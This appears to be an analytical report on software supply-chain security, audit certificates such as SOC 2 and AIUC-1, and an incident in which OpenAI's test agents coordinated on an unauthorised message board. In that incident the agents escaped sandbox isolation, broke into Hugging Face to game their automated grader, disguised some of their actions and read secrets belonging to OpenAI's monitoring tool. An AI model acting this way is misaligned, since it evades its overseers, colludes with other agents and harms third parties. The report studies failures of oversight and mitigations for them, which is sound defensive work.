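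The purchasing company controls only the last row. PyPI gives a three-day waiting period as an example, which would have been ample here, but urgent security fixes need an exception. PyPI also warns that a list of package names and version numbers is not a proper lock file, because it lacks the hashes that would reveal a changed file. An auditor who asks for "the pinned versions" could easily receive such a list.

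### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report can cover a service company's controls for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company's management chooses which of these to include, describes the system, identifies the risks and lists the controls. An accountant then gives an opinion on the description and the controls, under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

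A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also assesses whether those controls worked over a period, which makes it closer to an audit of the system in operation.

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a published example of Type I. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, chose only the security category. The auditor signed the report on 16 December, but the opinion applies to 1 August. The report covers METR's system for building and releasing software, but not the environments where developers experiment or Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. The auditor did not check Amazon's controls, and the conclusion holds only if they work as METR assumed.

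Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant To Security* (2024) covers the three months from 9 September to 9 December. Its conclusion depends on the controls of Iterative's customers and suppliers.

In a Type II examination, auditors usually check a sample of events. Suppose a company changes its code 1,000 times during the period and 20 of the changes skip the required review. An auditor who picks 25 changes at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 20. Sampling is a reasonable way to check whether staff generally follow a procedure, but it can miss the single exception an attacker needs.

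### LiteLLM's certificates and the dispute over Delve

LiteLLM said on its website that it had SOC 2 Type II certification and certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. On another page, it offered enterprise customers the reports on request, including one for SOC 2 Type I. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, had handled the earlier certification.

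Delve was already defending itself against accusations unrelated to the attack. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes anonymous articles in which a former client alleged that Delve generated fake compliance reports and used auditors that were fronts for dubious foreign firms. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds an allegation that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods ended.

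Delve denies all of this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions, and that reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates. Its founders called the articles a smear campaign. The startup accelerator Y Combinator has dropped Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

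These allegations about Delve's business don't establish that LiteLLM's own reports were faulty. There is also no evidence that a faulty report contributed to the attack.

The dispute raises a fair question about independence. The AICPA expects auditors to be independent in appearance as well as in fact. Delve says it gathers information from the customer, provides a draft report for the customer to edit, and can supply an auditor from its network. Help with drafting isn't improper in itself, since management is responsible for describing the system anyway. But an auditor who gets most of their work through one platform has a reason to please the company that runs it. Delve has since offered customers free re-audits by an auditor it introduces. A re-audit by an auditor the customer found independently would be more convincing.

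On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would renew both certifications with Vanta, another compliance platform, and look for independent auditors. The new SOC 2 Type II report was ready by 8 September. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says an independent auditor validated it, but doesn't name the auditor or mention ISO 27001.

### Would a sound report have covered this attack?

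A careful auditor could have found the weaknesses only if the description included the release system. A company that sells a hosted service might describe only that service. LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected, so a favourable report on it could have been accurate even on the day thousands of people installed the poisoned package. LiteLLM shared its earlier reports only on request, so the public can't check which system they described.

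If the release system was included, the result would depend on the controls that management listed. "We scan our code for vulnerabilities" is a common control, and METR makes a similar commitment. LiteLLM could have passed a test of that control because it did run a scanner, but the attackers got in through that scanner. A control such as "only the publishing step can read the publishing password" would have been much more useful. An auditor testing it would have found the shared environment, even before anyone tampered with Trivy.

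SOC 2 also has a criterion for managing suppliers, CC 9.2, under which auditors can report that a company manages them badly. It could apply to Trivy, but a company that counts only the firms it pays as suppliers may leave free software off its list. Even with a complete list, LiteLLM would not have known that somebody had hijacked Trivy five days earlier. Detecting the hijack requires monitoring between audits, though pinning Trivy would have kept the hijacked version out.

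### Certificates for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a newer certificate covering the behaviour of AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. Schellman, its first authorised auditor, says more than 60 security leaders helped develop the standard. The software-quality site arc42 cautions in *AIUC-1* that the standard is still one small company's commercial project.

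| | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner looks at | Controls that management lists for the system it describes | 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society |
| Technical tests | Depend on the controls listed | Attempts to cause prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, invented answers and harmful output |
| How often | Type I: one date. Type II: a period, after which the company needs a new report | Controls every year; technical tests at least every quarter |
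| Who does it | An independent accountant | AIUC runs the technical tests; an audit firm such as Schellman or BSI examines the controls |

The quarterly tests are an advantage for agents, because an agent's behaviour can change with every new model. A tester who sends altered invoices would quickly find that an invoice can redirect a payment. A SOC 2 auditor could miss this even after confirming that the purchasing company restricts access to its payment agent.

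Under both schemes, the company that wants the certificate normally pays for it, so an auditor who is too strict risks losing a client. AIUC-1 has a further conflict of interest in its technical tests. According to Schellman, AIUC first helps the customer fix any gaps and then runs the tests itself, while Schellman acts only as an independent assessor. Sensiba, another audit firm, works with the customer both to identify gaps and to demonstrate compliance.

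AIUC's answer is insurance. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Schellman's Danny Manimbo, argues that a tester whose certificate is tied to insurance through Lloyd's of London has something to lose if the agent fails. This is a better incentive than an ordinary audit fee, but its strength depends on how much of a loss AIUC itself would bear, because AIUC also benefits from certifying more customers.

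The podcast also presents passing thousands of simulated attacks as proof that can't be faked. Given what Nasr and colleagues found about filters, a buyer should ask whether the testers revised their attacks after each failed attempt.

The Cloud Security Alliance says that organisations with several agents typically certify the riskiest ones first. The purchasing company would therefore start with its payment agent, which might leave the research agent and its notes outside the assessment.

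These technical tests would not have caught the LiteLLM attack either. An agent that resisted every injected instruction on 23 March could still have installed the poisoned package the next morning. The annual review of controls might cover software suppliers, but it would have the same problems of scope and timing as SOC 2.

### What a buyer gains from a certificate

Certificates do make companies adopt basic precautions. METR's report describes quarterly reviews of access rights and a yearly risk analysis of Amazon's hosting. A small supplier might never do this work if no customer required it. A company with twenty software suppliers can't inspect them all itself, but a report at least gives it a list of stated controls to ask about.

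Customers have the leverage to demand this. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*, reports that AI startups are losing sales because they can't produce a SOC 2 report. The article covers an advertising campaign by Scytale, a compliance company that benefits from this message, but platform and agentic providers are also expected to produce such reports under CoSAI's framework. A buyer can go further and write the missing controls into the contract, such as requirements to use short-lived publishing credentials and to report a compromised release within hours.

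Users of most free software don't have that leverage. LiteLLM offered its reports to customers on its enterprise plan, but anyone could install the package from PyPI without a contract. Those who did had no access to the reports and no supplier commitments to enforce.

Commercial pressure can also lower the quality of SOC 2 reports. If a buyer checks only whether a report exists, the supplier has an incentive to choose the fastest and cheapest one. The buyer should instead read the report and check who signed it, what period it covers, whether it includes the release system, and which tests failed. It should then name someone on its own staff to approve updates to LiteLLM, because a supplier's certificate won't stop the buyer's servers from installing a poisoned version.

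## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Unlike the LiteLLM attackers, who were outsiders with a stolen password, these agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could hack and had not told them to attack anyone. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without direct access to the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages, got past the isolation and attacked Hugging Face together.

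*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

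OpenAI's agents became hostile through their own behaviour, without the takeover by an attacker that threat models usually consider. They were being tested on ExploitGym, in which an agent must find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among those 198.

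### The threats OpenAI planned for

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox. It designed the network controls around three risks: uncontrolled traffic leaving the sandbox, connections to forbidden destinations, and too little visibility into what a model was doing on the network. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that fetched them.

All three risks involve an agent and the outside world, and none involves two agents inside the research environment. OpenAI never states that it assumed its agents would act alone, but its technical report calls their coordination unexpected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, explains that the agents were meant to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing. The healthcare study that treated flows inside a trust boundary as secure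 did state its assumption, so readers could challenge it.

Many of the test runs shared a credential for the package service, by design. This was convenient because the agents needed similar packages, but it also gave them a shared space. In May, agents used the credential to start a message board there without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI also wanted to see which model did what, and the shared credential made this harder because it didn't identify the agent using it. Giving each running agent a separate identity, as CoSAI recommends, would have made the messages easier to trace but wouldn't have stopped them.

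A data-flow diagram could have exposed this. It would show the package service as a data store with an arrow to every sandbox. If any of the arrows also point back, agents have a route to one another. Checking who can write to a store and who reads from it would also have found the expense agent's invented rule.

OpenAI also ran the tests without the filters that block hacking in its products, to measure the models' full ability. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it made containment more dependent on the sandbox and network controls. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

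The threat model probably underestimated the attacker as well. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are limited by human attention. But ExploitGym was meant to measure how well the models could hack, so its sandbox needed to be able to contain a model that turned out to be very good at it.

### The warnings

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | Decision |
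|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team that OpenAI does not name | OpenAI describes no change to the tests |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call response staff | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | The package service had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | Incident responders and the leaders responsible for them | They took the service offline, fixed it and rebuilt it |
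| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Not public | Somebody approved or allowed the restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | None |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials | Incident responders | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI attributed the intrusion to its agents and told Hugging Face |

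In May, about six weeks before the intrusion, a team noticed both parts of the threat: agents communicating and agents reaching the internet. OpenAI doesn't disclose whom the team told or whether the team had the power to pause anything.

The alert on 27 June is more troubling because the detection worked. The tool flagged the activity, and the responders correctly traced it to the tests and the message board, but they let the run continue. OpenAI hasn't explained why. One possible explanation is that the alert looked like proof that the test was running properly, since agents are expected to hack in a hacking test.

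The run went on for another week, until the agents' activity overloaded the package service. This time the responders revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the routes the agents had used and restricted what agents could request from the service. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the company that makes the software.

These fixes dealt with a compromised service but not with a group of agents working together, because the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although OpenAI's responders had traced an alert to it eight days earlier. The rebuild wiped the board as a side effect.

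There was little evidence that the fixes worked. OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. If the attempts were independent, three failures in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate was below about 63%. OpenAI had in effect blocked a fixed set of attacks, and the agents then adapted. An attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

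Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July. OpenAI says this attack played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert. Hugging Face would probably have identified the source of the intrusion anyway, since its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

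### Who could have stopped the tests?

The on-call staff could apparently have had the run stopped on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they "determined" it could continue, but OpenAI's technical report uses "advised", so somebody else may have made the decision. The leaders who handled the July outage were able to take systems offline, and did. Nobody outside OpenAI knows who approved the restart on 7 July, or whether that person had heard about the events of May and June.

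*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report based on internal emails. According to the report, two employees told top executives months before the incident that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. Their warning was about monitoring in general and did not predict that agents would cooperate, but better monitoring was one of the measures that could have caught the agents.

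Each group therefore had part of the information, and no public document names a single accountable party, in CoSAI's sense, for the decision to keep testing. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary it writes "should have".

### The planned mitigations

OpenAI published its plan on 26 August. The table matches the main measures to the failures.

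| Failure | Mitigation | Owner and test in the August documents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate runs exchanged messages through a shared service | Removal of the package service from the research environment (done); isolation or replacement of other shared services | No owner named; no test results |
| Agents that left the sandbox could reach the internet | Stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network isolation | No owner named; automated tests still in development |
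| Nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning | Monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | No owner named; an estimate of how the monitors would have performed in July |
| The warnings of May and June did not reach the leaders | Severity levels that trigger escalation; alerts that page staff at any hour | Teams still to be specified; no drill described |
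| Staff let the run continue on 27 June | A 30-minute limit on deciding whether an alert is false; tools for stopping tests across the company | Decision rights still to be clarified; no drill described |
| Training had sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds | Rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken; thresholds for intervening in training | No owner named; no test results |

OpenAI may well have assigned owners internally. It says that its Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the work. These bodies can ask whether a mitigation exists, but someone else has to build it. The missing decision rights matter most because they include who may pause a test and who may approve restarting it. Seven weeks after the 7 July restart, OpenAI was still promising to settle who held those rights.

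The **30-minute limit** is a good rule because it makes pausing the default, instead of continuing. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so the run should have stopped under this rule. However, OpenAI describes the limit as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning, while the 27 June alert came from a network security tool. An auditor should check that the limit covers alerts from both sources.

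The response time also looks adequate. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, so a decision could take about an hour in all. In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers. An hour would have been fast enough if the monitor had flagged the first step and somebody had answered the page. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody responded.

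According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, though this would only have helped if the person paged had acted. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so testing them on the same incident may overstate how well they work. A better test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor's developers had not seen.

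OpenAI also found that giving the models the instructions and surrounding software from its products could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But tests like these involve many agents. If 700 agents would otherwise have joined an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven, and agents that share a message board can all read what one of them discovers.

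The plan omits two simpler measures, which are capping agents' effort and screening out tasks that look impossible. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work on a task, so a cap enforced in ordinary code might have prevented much of the activity. With these measures, OpenAI would learn less about what the models can do with a large budget on very hard problems, which it wanted to know. They would still be reasonable defaults until the new sandboxes have passed their tests.

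OpenAI now treats unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to escalate, which adds the missing threat to the list. An auditor could test the isolation by giving an agent in one run a secret word and asking it to get the word to an agent in another run. If the word arrives, the isolation has failed, even if neither agent has reached the internet. The test needs many agents and a long time limit, because isolation that holds against two agents for an hour may not hold against a thousand agents working for days.

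The monitors also need protection. On 19 July the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. OpenAI now recommends assuming that models may attack the controls. The purchasing company could take the equivalent precaution by running its monthly comparison with the bank statement on a system that none of its agents can reach.

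### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist did the work. They took no payment, which removes the conflict of interest that affects most security certification. However, OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

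| Term | What the reviewers had | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Too short to read the material themselves |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI; nearly all the data came from 7 July or later | Little evidence about June and none about May |
| Questions | Seven, all about the models, the test and the agents' behaviour | No findings on safeguards, on OpenAI's own investigation or on its planned fixes |
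| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything not already public, apart from the general terms of the review | Readers rely on the reviewers' statement about what is missing |
| Data | Whatever OpenAI supplied, with no direct access to its systems | The reviewers could ask for more but could not look for themselves |
| Main model | No access | No way to rerun the events |

The review excluded most of what an auditor of the threat model would want to know. The reviewers did not examine why the May team's warning led to no action, why the run continued after 27 June or who approved the restart. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Almost everything in the table of warnings therefore relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working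 for OpenAI's lawyers.

A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI dictated the terms of the audit and allowed access to only one week of data. That fits the reviewers' description of their data, although the official period was longer. The letter also says researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, which Blumenthal takes as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

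OpenAI's redaction rights seem to have done limited damage to the report. Wijk and colleagues state that they marked every redaction important to their conclusions. One of these redactions covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which is an unfortunate gap because OpenAI itself believes that training contributed to the agents' behaviour. The reviewers also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, and readers can't compare the drafts.

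The review was originally planned for two days on site, which would have been too short because important data arrived late. For their first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample selected this way can't be used to estimate how many agents declined to take part. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, of agents that had used the message board. The reviewers then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

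The reviewers could not query the main model, an internal research model that was behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. Restricting access was a sensible precaution, but it left the reviewers with only records of what had happened. They could not test whether the agents would have stopped, or done something worse, under different circumstances.

The weakest part of the method was the analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also one of the two that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. The reviewers found errors in the analysis that they had missed for some time, and worried that the model described the agents too charitably. They noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule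 it out. If OpenAI had agreed to share the transcripts with another developer's model, having that model repeat part of the work would have been a useful check.

### What the outsiders added

OpenAI did not say in either of its August accounts how many agents were involved. The count by the reviewers, who had no product to defend, shows that the intrusion was a large collective effort.

The reviewers gave a clearer account of the motive than OpenAI's technical report, which describes agents looking online for solutions. They told Fortune that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI also states in its summary that many agents carried on after they had the answers. As a mitigation,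 hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

The two accounts also differ on the agents' records. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. The reviewers found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had disguised some of their actions, all apparently in small trials. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the reviewers examined. Somebody should check whether they are, since the new monitoring depends on the logs.

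An outside review can also publish what the company would rather leave out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and includes none of the employees'. The outside reviewers quoted the models at length, but nobody has published the employees' account of the decision on 27 June. The Office of Representative Casar called OpenAI's reply to a request for its logs insufficient because OpenAI had not released them.

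A review of this kind depends on staff who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the investigation. One of those two was METR's technical contact, who says OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The three wrote that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving auditors less access. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but employees may now be more careful about what they tell a reviewer.

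### The European Commission's inquiry

A regulator doesn't have to accept terms like these. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The Commission's AI Office had asked both companies for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews article. The AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Most of what OpenAI had kept out of METR and Redwood's review concerned security and monitoring.

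On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January. The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

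The legal basis for enforcement under the EU's AI Act is uncertain because the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such a failure. OpenAI could also argue in its defence that the intrusion happened about three weeks before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

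Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August. The office can use a subpoena to demand internal messages from May and June, which would be the most direct evidence of who knew about the message board and what they did about it.
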